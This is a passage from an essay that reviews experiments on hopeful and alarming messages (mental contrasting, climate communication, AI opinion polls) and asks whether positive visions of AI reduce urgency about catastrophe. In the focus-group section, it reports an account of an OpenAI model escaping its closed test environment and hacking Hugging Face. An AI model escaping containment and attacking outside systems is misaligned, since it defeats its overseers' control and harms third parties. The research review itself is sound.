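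Meta-analyses find modest benefits from mental contrasting. Cross and Sheffield (2019), in *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change*, pooled 12 studies and found an average gain of roughly 0.3 standard deviations within a month. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) found a gain of about a third of a standard deviation across 21 studies that combined contrasting with if-then plans ("if I feel tired after work, I will go for a run anyway"). With a gain of 0.3, the average person who used the method did better than about 62% of those who did not. Contrasting therefore helps a little with private goals such as exercise or study. This doesn't show that picturing success without an obstacle does harm, since people who use contrasting may simply gain from thinking about obstacles.

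### From private wishes to the future of AI

Most of this research studies people picturing goals of their own that they would have to work for themselves. A student's studying largely determines her grade, but a reader's efforts make almost no difference to whether the world handles advanced AI safely. The charity experiments are closest to the AI case because participants imagined a public problem already solved, then decided whether to help. If they held back because they pictured others solving it, the effect could be stronger for AI, which most readers already regard as somebody else's job.

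The experiments were also much shorter than a career. The longest randomised one here lasted a week, and the two-year result comes from the Munich students, who were not assigned to daydream. An engineer may read one hopeful essay in half an hour and spend years deciding what to work on. No experiment described here lasted long enough to show whether the effect would fade by the next morning or build up in someone whose colleagues talk about utopia every day.

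The evidence for harm from fantasies is also statistically weak. Many of the key differences fall close to the threshold of p = 0.05, which a result should cross by luck about one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Large effects in adequate samples would usually fall further below it. Oettingen co-wrote all four main papers, so their agreement is less reassuring than confirmation from unconnected laboratories would be. An outside study by Sherman and colleagues in 1981 did find that people who imagined failing at anagrams beforehand solved more of them than people who imagined succeeding. But the result reversed when participants first had to state how well they expected to do, and readers of an essay on AI may well form a view of the odds as they read.

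Some evidence suggests that picturing a good outcome increases effort on easy tasks. In a 1982 experiment, people who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to return a prepaid postcard and to accept a free trial. Kappes and colleagues suggest that a fantasy about a candidate might win over a voter already in the booth but make her less likely to get there. Signing an open letter about AI is easy and leaving a job to work on alignment is hard, so an experimenter who asked readers of a hopeful essay only for a signature could miss a loss of effort on harder tasks. Experiments with messages about climate change and AI are closer to this case because people read about a shared danger, but they have the same limitation.

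Even Oettingen and Mayer think fantasies can help people who are still exploring what they might become or do, because these people gain from images that the hardships of reality do not restrict. Rudolf and Florence want visions for a similar purpose, to help people choose a common goal. On this view, a vision does the most good before its readers have settled on a goal, and may do harm once they have one and need to work for it.

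### Visions that resemble a fantasy, and visions that resemble contrasting

The later parts of Rudolf and Florence's essay look most like the scenes in these experiments, because the trouble is over and the reader has nothing to do. The essay does present an obstacle when it warns that alignment and control remain unsolved, but the warning comes before the pleasant part. Oettingen's research suggests that this order is less effective at motivating effort. A writer could easily test this by moving the warning to the end and asking readers to do something demanding.

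Plan A has far more obstacles on the way to its good ending. Including steps is not enough unless they look hard, because patients in the hip study idealised the process as well as the outcome, imagining themselves walking easily down the stairs to the newspaper stand. The steps in Plan A do look hard, but the scenario is chronological, so the difficulties come before the reward. A reader who has seen the summary knows the ending first and may come closer to contrasting. Most of the obstacles are also for governments to overcome, so an ordinary reader would still have to work out what stands in her own way.

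Barak's *You will be OK* mainly offers an expectation rather than a fantasy, because it tells readers how likely a good outcome is. High expectations were associated with more success in all four groups that Oettingen and Mayer studied, but those people were predicting their own success based on their past performance. Nobody has past experience of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and a reader who expects to be fine whatever she does has no goal to work towards.

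Contrasting also has a risk that matters more for AI than for exercise. People who picture a wonderful future, then look hard at the obstacles and decide they can't overcome them, tend to give up on the wish. That is sensible if the wish is a career in ballet, but much less so if it is the survival of civilization, where even a small chance of helping may be worth the work. A vision that describes the obstacles honestly could therefore motivate readers who believe they can help and discourage those who already doubt it.

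## What hopeful messages did in climate experiments

Climate campaigners have argued about hope for years, in much the same terms as people who worry about AI. Some think that gloomy news has worn the public out and that people need reasons for hope. Others fear "hopium", a blend of "hope" and "opium" that means hope so pleasant it sedates people. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, connect the word with two ways of coping with stress. A hopeful person may work on the problem because a better future now seems possible, or she may use the hope to calm herself and feel less need to hurry.

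### Optimistic against pessimistic messages

In 2014, for the first time in 40 years, global carbon emissions did not grow. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, wanted to know whether news of such progress would motivate people to do more about climate change. They first surveyed 574 people and found that negative emotions were strongly linked to motivation to reduce climate change and to a sense of efficacy, while hopeful emotions were linked much more weakly to both.

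In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting global emissions. Those who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, and felt less distress about it, than those who read the pessimistic one. As a result, the optimistic message did less to increase motivation. It also did not strengthen readers' sense of efficacy, though some advocates of hope had predicted that it would. Hornsey and Fielding conclude that the fear of complacency was justified. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the optimistic message reduced the risk that readers perceived without increasing the share of it they thought effort could remove.

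Of the climate experiments described here, this one gives the urgency claim the most support, but its key comparison is with the pessimistic message, which may account for the whole gap. The calmer readers were also not necessarily complacent in Kawall's sense, since emissions really had stopped growing.

Other researchers have compared optimistic and pessimistic messages and found different results. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which some participants read that bees were dying "at an alarming rate" and others read an optimistic version. The pessimistic version aroused stronger emotions, which led readers to see climate change as more of a risk. MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, add that pessimistic messages about beekeeping also strengthened people's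 belief that their own actions affect the climate, the opposite of what advocates of hope would expect.

MacKinnon and colleagues then ran their own experiment that measured real behaviour. They randomly gave 140 North American adults one of two invented magazine articles adapted from real news. One described successes such as saving endangered species, and the other described damage that it was too late to stop. Participants could then donate their one-dollar payment to the World Wildlife Fund and leave an email address to join a fictitious environmental group. Seventeen donated and 65 left an address.

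Readers of the hopeful article felt 0.42 points more optimistic afterwards on a five-point scale, and more optimistic people were somewhat more likely to donate. But the article's effect on donations through optimism was tiny (0.04 on a standardised scale), and the results do not include the number of donors in each group. The hopeless article also presented action as useless, so the experiment compares hope with fatalism. It is therefore stronger evidence for the reply that hope prevents fatalism than against the urgency claim.

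A frightening message can also lead people to reject the danger. *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which participants read an article that began with United Nations data on warming and ended with either apocalyptic warnings or possible solutions, such as new technology. People who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming, while the warnings made readers more sceptical. This result may matter for AI because many people still doubt that it poses a catastrophic danger. However, the result concerns belief, and people can accept that a danger exists and still do nothing about it.

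### Comparisons with a neutral message

In a meta-analysis, Geiger and colleagues combined 46 studies from 38 articles published since 2010. Twenty-four of the studies were experiments, which together tested 33 ways of making people more hopeful. Where an experiment had several comparison groups, they chose the one closest to a neutral message about climate change. They looked at engagement, which included support for climate policies, intentions to act, behaviour and seeking information.

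Hopeful messages had an average effect on engagement of 0.08 standard deviations (d = 0.08). The average person who received one was more engaged than about 53% of the people who did not, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. The plausible range for the average, 0.002 to 0.17, barely excludes zero. Results varied so much that a new experiment might find anything from moderate harm (−0.31) to a useful gain (0.48). Different kinds of hope had different effects.

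| What researchers gave people | Times tested | Effect on engagement (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A long experience, such as a training programme or simulation | 2 | 0.49 |
| A message that the reader can help | 2 | 0.18 |
| A message that the problem is important | 6 | 0.12 |
| A message that society can deal with the problem | 12 | 0.05 |
| A mixture of these | 8 | 0.04 |
| A message that conditions can stay the same if people act | 3 | −0.19 |

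Only the long experiences had an effect clearly beyond chance, and neither of those studies had a control group. The researchers compared participants before and after, so part of the gain may come from whatever led people to sign up for a course or a simulation. The negative figure in the last row, which Geiger and colleagues round to −0.18 in their abstract, narrowly misses statistical significance. The three experiments behind it also had no neutral group. They compared the promise of unchanged conditions with a description of severe losses, and Geiger and colleagues point out that the description may have motivated people without the promise demotivating anyone.

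The message that society can deal with the problem is the most common kind of hopeful message and the most similar to a positive vision of AI. The plausible range for its average effect is −0.04 to 0.14, so it changed engagement little in either direction. This is a better test of the urgency claim than Hornsey and Fielding's comparison with pessimism, and it gives the claim little support. However, most of the experiments measured engagement right after the message, and only three of the 24 checked it later.

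Many of these messages described recent policies or available solutions, not life after the problem was over. *Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) tested something more like a positive vision, with 382 American adults randomly assigned to read one of four short blog posts. "Our Bright Climate Future" described a world in 2040 where people had come together, burning fossil fuels could be illegal, and farming restored local ecosystems. "Our Dark Climate Future" described floods, heat and disease after people had failed to act. A third post presented the dark future and then the bright one, and a fourth was about handwashing. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

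| | Bright future | Dark future | Dark, then bright | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | 3.99 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Fear | 2.07 | 3.88 | 3.21 | 1.63 |
| Arguing against the post | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.54 | 2.86 |
| Intention to take climate action | 3.78 | 4.20 | 3.68 | 3.65 |

None of the posts significantly changed people's intentions to act. People who read about the bright future intended to do about as much as people who read about handwashing, so there is no sign that the vision made them complacent. It raised hope compared with the dark future, but not reliably compared with handwashing, and it did not make a good future easier to imagine. With about 95 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small loss of motivation. Troy and colleagues also asked how afraid people felt at that moment, which does not show how large they thought the danger was.

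Readers argued with the message about a bright future, a drawback that people who worry about complacency rarely mention. Those who doubted that citizens or the government could deal with climate change argued the most, and arguing was associated with weaker intentions to act. Readers with above-average faith in collective action became more hopeful. A positive vision may therefore encourage people who already believe in cooperation but irritate the people it most needs to persuade.

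Readers of the post that described the dark future and then the bright one were about as afraid as those who saw only the dark future, and no more hopeful than the handwashing group. Troy and colleagues suggest that the dark future may have overshadowed the bright one. They did not test putting the bright future first, the order that research on mental contrasting would support.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison, a "tournament" in which researchers test many approaches at once. The accompanying data paper, *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, lists 59,508 participants in 63 countries and 11 approaches, all proposed by experts. In *The Upside of Climate Pessimism*, a 2024 opinion article in Undark, the journalist Katarina Zimmer summarises the result in one sentence, writing that messages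 about catastrophe alone motivated less action than messages about solutions. Her summary leaves out which actions were measured and whether the solutions came with a picture of a good future, so it is weak evidence about the effect of visions.

Tournaments are useful mainly for comparing popular ideas under the same conditions. In a later one, reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although large environmental organisations recommend it. The same may be true of hopeful messages in conservation. Kidd, Bekessy and Garrard (2019), in *Neither hope nor fear*, found a consensus among conservationists in favour of optimistic messages, but little evidence that these messages change what people do.

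### What people are hopeful about

Surveys suggest a stronger link between hope and action than the experiments do. Across the studies in which Geiger and colleagues could compare people's hope with their engagement, the average correlation was r = 0.18. If both hope and engagement follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average hope are also above average in engagement, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

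The average combines kinds of hope with very different correlations. When people felt hopeful about actions they could take themselves or with others, the correlation was 0.40, which raises the figure from 56 to about 63. When they were hopeful because they thought climate change was not a serious problem, or that something other than people would solve it, the correlation was −0.40, which lowers the figure to about 37. Hope about climate change in general had a correlation of only 0.13.

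The surveys cannot show that hope causes action. All the purely correlational studies measured both at a single time, and taking part in a campaign may itself make people hopeful. A sense of efficacy could also produce both hope and action. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which the link between hope and engagement vanished, or even reversed, once the researchers controlled for efficacy. After Geiger and colleagues removed one extreme result, the interventions that raised hope most did not increase engagement more than the others. They therefore do not conclude that raising hope makes people act. They also find no general sign that it makes people act less, with possible exceptions for hope that rests on denial and for messages about keeping things as they are. They limit their conclusions to climate change, and few of their studies included activists or other committed people.

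Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, divided hope and doubt into kinds that go with action and kinds that go with inaction. In spring 2013 they asked Americans who believed in global warming what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce it. The most common answer about hope was that nothing made them hopeful (17%), followed by seeing other people make an effort (16%). The most common doubt was that most people give the problem a low priority (25%). That December, 1,310 people rated statements based on these answers.

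*Constructive hope* is the belief that people can and will deal with the problem. *False hope* is the belief that nobody needs to worry because nature, or science and technology, will take care of it. *Constructive doubt* is the suspicion that people will not do enough, while *fatalistic doubt* is the belief that nothing they do could help. People who scored one standard deviation higher on constructive hope supported climate policies more strongly by 0.20 standard deviations, and the corresponding increase for constructive doubt was 0.14. People who scored one standard deviation higher on either false hope or fatalistic doubt supported the policies less, by 0.25 standard deviations. Willingness to take political action followed a similar pattern.

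Constructive hope also had a stronger link with willingness to act among people who had more constructive doubt. Someone who thinks that humanity can succeed, but that it is not yet trying hard enough, has both a goal and an obstacle in mind. False hope and fatalistic doubt tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.64. A person who expects nature to fix the climate has little reason to think that human effort matters.

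Marlon and colleagues also relied on surveys, so their results can't establish cause either. They asked people what they would do if a friend requested it, not what they had already done. They chose the label "false hope" over "faith" partly because the beliefs it describes were associated with inaction, so the label does not show that those beliefs are mistaken.

### The demand for hope

In *Hope vs Hopium*, Gottlieb objects to the whole debate between hope and doom. He thinks pressure to be hopeful leads climate writers to assure readers after each alarming finding that the move to clean energy is inevitable, although people could easily undo the little progress made so far. He also accuses scientists, reporters and journals of softening their language to avoid frightening the public, and warns that this paternalism makes climate policy an easier target for far-right populists.

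Gottlieb is harshest about campaigners' attacks on "doomers", people they accuse of having given up. He argues that the accusation mainly silences those who doubt that capitalism can solve the climate crisis, because it treats a radical diagnosis as despair. On this view, a hopeful message can do harm by narrowing what people may say in public, even if every reader stays as motivated as before. The experiments could not detect this effect because they measure individual readers. Gottlieb argues from examples and does not measure it either. He still favors a different kind of hope, one that comes from explaining what drives the crisis and where people have leverage.

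The fatalism that hope is meant to cure may be less common than campaigners fear. According to the social scientist John Kotcher, quoted in Undark, the share of Americans who think it is too late to act on climate change has stayed around 13% for years. Some pessimists also work better with the worst outcome in mind. Psychologists call them defensive pessimists because they use anxiety about failure to prevent it. In a 2008 experiment, they did relatively badly on a word puzzle after imagining a positive scenario and much better after imagining a negative one. Nobody has tested whether this holds for shared dangers, but if it does, a hopeful essay could make the people who are working hardest less effective.

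### How AI differs from climate change

People can do less about AI than about climate change. Climate researchers count campaigning as engagement, but also taking the bus and eating less meat, which a worried person can do the same day. Most people who worry about AI can sign a petition, give money or write to a politician, but only a few can move into safety work. In the climate studies, hope about one's own actions had the strongest link with engagement, and most positive visions of AI are least able to offer that kind of hope. The climate results might still apply to petitions and letters, since Geiger and colleagues found about the same link between hope and action in public campaigning (0.19) as in private habits (0.21).

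There is also no regular public measure of whether the danger from AI is growing or shrinking, whereas the message Hornsey and Fielding tested relied on carbon emissions, which scientists estimate every year. Reassuring claims about AI are therefore harder to check, though they may also be less convincing. The nearest equivalent to their message would be a company's announcement that its newest model had passed more safety tests, not an essay about a future without disease.

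Experts agree less about the danger of AI than about climate change. The great majority of climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, so researchers can treat hope based on denying the problem as a mistake. Researchers who classed Barak's view of AI as false hope would be taking sides in an open dispute. They could avoid this by asking people how large they think the risk is, and then whether they do as much as that estimate would justify.

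Climate and AI visions also differ in how people reach the good future. In the bright 2040 that Troy and colleagues described, people got there by giving up fossil fuels, the cause of the danger. In most positive visions of AI, the cures and wealth come from the same technology that threatens catastrophe. Wanting the climate vision gives a reader a reason to cut emissions, but a reader who wants the AI vision may simply want the technology sooner. Few of the climate experiments promised people anything new, so they offer little evidence on this difference. The messages in the three studies of unchanged conditions promised only that people would keep what they already had, and Geiger and colleagues recommend that future researchers test messages about real gains, such as better health and new jobs.

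## What optimistic and alarming messages about AI do to public opinion

Researchers have begun to test messages about AI itself, mostly by asking about jobs, energy and regulation. The people who read these messages were already uneasy about AI. Hopeful visions can't have calmed the public very much if most people are still worried.

### A worried public

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 17% of Americans expect AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, 42% expect it to be bad, and 32% think the good and the bad will balance. Toscano and Stone's *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (2026) asked almost 6,200 people to pick one of four descriptions of AI, and 36% picked "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies,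 which has warned against stopping states from regulating AI, but the other polls also found more concern than enthusiasm. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 56% were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, and 18% were more excited.

The concern extends to catastrophe, at least when pollsters mention it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. But people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and this one joins two claims, so someone who merely wants Congress to look into the matter would probably agree too. In a harder test, the institute made people choose between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI's opportunities, and 69% chose review while 19% chose opportunities.

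Many people are worried about AI but hopeful about part of it. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, while 19% expected a positive effect on the economy. A majority therefore already accepts one of the main promises of positive visions, but only a small minority expects AI to be good for the country.

People who are hopeful about AI in general do want less regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected an even balance and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. This doesn't show that hope reduced the demand for rules, since politics could account for part of the gap. 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little, and Republicans were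 also more excited about AI in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

Worry also does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. In various polls, about 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but most people consider a catastrophe unlikely. Such a public could dislike AI and still be complacent in Kawall's sense of underestimating what a situation demands.

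Polls also cannot show how worried people would have been if nobody had written hopeful essays. Most of those polled have probably never read one. The engineers, investors and officials who do read them are too few to change a national poll result, but their complacency could do more harm than everybody else's.

### Messages about AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran one of the experiments that come closest to testing the urgency claim. They recruited 2,142 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to read a positive text, a negative text or nothing. Those given the positive text read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon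 power. Those given the negative text read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text cited either a scientist or a news article, and which source it cited made little difference.

Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the difference in answers between those who read a text and those who read nothing.

| Statement | After the positive text | After the negative text |
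|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| The government should support AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| I will use AI chatbots more in the next six months | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages in their abstract, but they are more cautious in their analysis. Support fell by 4.2 points, with a p-value of 0.069. This misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even though they used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it looks for a change only in the predicted direction. When the positive text cited a news article, the drop was 6.0 points and statistically significant. People who read nothing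 scored 41.7 on average, so the typical reader would still favour stricter rules after a drop of 4.2 points.

The subject was also the environment, not catastrophe. The positive text gave readers information about the harm that the regulation would address, and someone who learns that AI may reduce emissions has a sensible reason to want fewer environmental rules for AI companies. An essay about cured diseases gives no comparable information about the chance of losing control of AI, so a reader who worried less about that after reading it would be making a mistake. The urgency claim is about whether people make this mistake. Brodeur and colleagues came closest to testing it when they asked about AI's effect on humanity, and the positive text changed almost nothing in the answers.

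That result also calls for caution. The positive text dealt only with buildings, while the negative one dealt with AI in general, so the negative text may have affected wider opinions because its subject was broader. A hopeful text as broad as a typical vision of the AI future might have done the same.

The positive text's largest effect on policy views was a 15.4-point rise in support for subsidies. The evidence that hopeful readers wanted more of the technology was clearer than any evidence that they wanted fewer rules. By analogy, someone who reads a positive vision of advanced AI might still favour safety rules but also want the government to speed up development, which could work against those rules.

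These participants may have been unusually friendly to AI. Those who read nothing thought, on average, that AI would be slightly good for the environment (8.5). AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that Americans are nearly twice as likely to say AI will do the environment more harm than good as to say the opposite.

### Political statements about jobs

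Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used a larger sample and came closer to measuring action. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly assigned them to read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two and stressed that the future was uncertain.

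Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this by 2.6 percentage points and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, which suggests that a hopeful message need not reduce demand for action if it also describes the dangers.

The results for particular policies were less clear-cut. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education spending, though some of the increases for regulation and education only approached statistical significance. After an optimistic message, someone may say that politicians should leave AI alone but still support more spending on education.

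Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Of those who had read no statement, 45% were willing to sign one. Reading either the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered that share by about three percentage points. This is the best experimental evidence that hopeful talk about AI can reduce action, but it only partly supports the claim that such talk works by reducing urgency. The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign a petition, so a loss of concern cannot explain its effect. Uncertainty may have put people off signing instead. The measure also counted willingness to sign the optimistic petition, so some of the lost signatures may have been in favour of AI.

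Nearly 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% went to the website and signed one. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it is about the economy, so it does not show how people would respond to a message about survival.

### Alarming messages usually have more effect

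A hopeful message can improve people's opinion of AI without making them want less regulation. In a May 2024 survey of about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health, work, safety and schools. They rated AI's benefits against its risks about a quarter of a point more favourably, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen only a definition of AI. But they thought federal regulation no less important, and they agreed just as strongly that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI. A matching article about risks increased support for both regulation and this kind of caution.

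Very short messages have done even less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) describes an experiment with single sentences. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read none, 59% among those who read about AI improving lives and solving many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read a warning that it could spell the end of humanity. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

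These results resemble Hornsey and Fielding's finding that pessimistic news about the climate moved people more than good news did. In most of the AI experiments, the hopeful message had a small effect and the alarming one had a larger effect, though Brodeur and colleagues found the reverse for subsidies. If the same pattern holds for messages about catastrophe, the main drawback of publishing a hopeful essay may be that its author could have published a warning instead. People who want the public to be alarmed would then have reason to prefer warnings, even if hopeful visions do no harm.

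### Whether one worry displaces another

Critics of extinction warnings suspect that talk about the end of humanity distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its potential benefits.

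Warnings about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. With or without the warnings, present harms concerned them much more. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not treat the two kinds of risk as a choice, and Hoes adds that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to current ones.

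This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that each new fear must displace an old one. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* argues more generally that such worries add to one another. Hope could still displace worry, because a message that AI will make the world wonderful can give someone a reason to doubt that it might kill everyone. Someone who hears that AI discriminates against job applicants can still believe that it might kill everyone, and may even find that easier to believe, since both suggest that its makers are careless.

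Hoes and Gilardi designed these experiments to test whether one warning weakens another, and their main findings concern warnings. Although the experiments included headlines about AI's benefits, they did not test positive visions. The headlines present claims about benefits without describing a world in which people enjoy them, and Oettingen's research on daydreams suggests that this difference matters.

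Survey answers may also differ from what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI systems as human, accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects public agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee with time for one hearing on AI must choose its subject, even though individuals can easily worry about two risks at once.

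### Which messages people find convincing

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

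Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Visions of a good future don't remind people of death, but the other two problems should affect them just as much. A yearly payment of $1.6 million, for example, is as far from most people's experience as extinction. They also note that people already active in AI safety may be unusual, because they can think about mortal danger and keep working. Campaigners who judge a message by its effect on themselves could therefore misjudge its effect on others, whether they find positive visions dangerous or inspiring.

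The researchers' test included no hopeful message and lacked a control group that saw no message. It only ranks warnings against each other, so even the top-ranked one might motivate hardly anyone, and the lowest-ranked might still motivate some people. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI or advise on policy, and the ranking supports the strategy they recommend of using everyday concerns to build demand for regulation.

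A vision can only reassure people who believe it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal groups turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script in favour of safety rules and an opposing "techno-optimistic" one. Participants did not believe many of the claims that AI would transform health, lifespans, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or become a patient tutor for children.

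The groups doubted warnings of catastrophe too, until they heard about a real event. The July script included warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, and conservatives in particular were unconvinced. For August, Engagious replaced these with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its closed test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then found catastrophic risks plausible. Many had not heard of the incident and were horrified.

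Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear different scripts, so other news between July and August may have contributed to the change. The company was looking for a persuasive case for regulation, so it had little reason to write the best possible optimistic script. But the disbelief matches what Troy and colleagues saw when people disputed an optimistic vision of the climate in 2040. If people mostly disbelieve such visions, the visions are unlikely to make the general public complacent or give it much hope.

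Toscano and Stone found more sympathy for modest optimism. They showed voters quotations without the speakers' names. Thirty-eight percent agreed with Altman's claim that AI will speed up science and that "the future can be vastly better than the present", and 18% disagreed. Voters split almost evenly on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and not a risk to fear, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Both quotations are hopeful, but Andreessen's also denies the danger, so the urgency claim may apply better to writing like his than to hopeful writing in general. His moral language could also explain the difference, and only an experiment that varied one element at a time could separate the two explanations.

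### What a direct test would need

None of the experiments described here tested the exact urgency claim by randomly assigning people to a vivid account of a good future with advanced AI and then measuring their concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi measured that concern, but their hopeful material consisted of headlines. Readers of the 2024 mock article saw a longer hopeful text, but were then asked about regulation and AI's general benefits and risks.

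Researchers can make a distant future vivid. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own life under a policy they have not experienced. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing their own made the issues feel closer to people's lives, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on their policy views varied more, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

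Both of the personal stories were about harm. In the science-funding experiment, the expert's story was a hopeful one about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, and other people used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The personal story about delayed care had an effect 0.16 standard deviations larger than the hopeful story and 0.10 larger than the unrelated writing, though the second gap was too small to rule out chance. The hopeful story therefore did no more for science funding than the unrelated writing. Having people use the system to write about their own lives after AI has cured a disease in their family would be a much more demanding test of the urgency claim than a news headline.

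The test would also have to be large. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Halving the effect quadruples the number needed. Detecting an effect of 0.08, the average that Geiger and colleagues found for hopeful climate messages, would therefore take 394 × (0.2 ÷ 0.08)², or about 2,460 people per group.

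Measuring what people do is even harder than measuring what they say. If 3% of a group that size signed a real petition, as in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, it would get about 74 signatures. A positive vision that cut signatures by a tenth would remove about seven, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

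## Visions that assume alignment is solved

Critics charge that most positive visions of AI mislead readers about whether anyone knows how to align it. A vision in which superintelligence cures diseases and nobody needs a job assumes that someone has solved alignment, but its author may have written very little about how. Such a text can mislead a reader about this even if it leaves her as worried about AI as before.

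### Supposing, asserting and leaving out

An author can suppose that people will solve alignment, assert that they will, or never mention alignment. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, supposes it when he describes the world "if everything goes right". He doesn't say there how likely that is, so a failure of alignment would not refute his description. An author who asserts that people will solve alignment is making a prediction, and readers can ask for the reasons. If an author never mentions alignment, readers have to supply the assumption themselves, and those who have not heard of the problem won't notice they are doing so.

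The same sentence can serve different purposes depending on where it appears. "By 2045, AI systems run the hospitals" is a supposition in a novel and an assertion in a ministry's forecast, and in a company's advertisement it may be a way to avoid discussing alignment.

### The critics' argument and the objections to it

Critics argue that these visions lead readers to underestimate the danger. In their view, readers remember the good future but forget that it depends on solving alignment. They think this condition matters more than the future described, because alignment is the hardest part of the whole undertaking.

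Suppose, for example, that a writer thinks there is an even chance that people will solve alignment, an 80% chance of a good future if they do, and no chance if they don't. Overall she puts the chance of a good future at 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. A reader who forgets the condition will put it at 80%, and so put the risk at 20% when the writer puts it at 60%. If a good future is worth 100, as in the earlier arithmetic, a safety effort that removes a quarter of the risk is worth 15 to the writer and only 5 to the reader.

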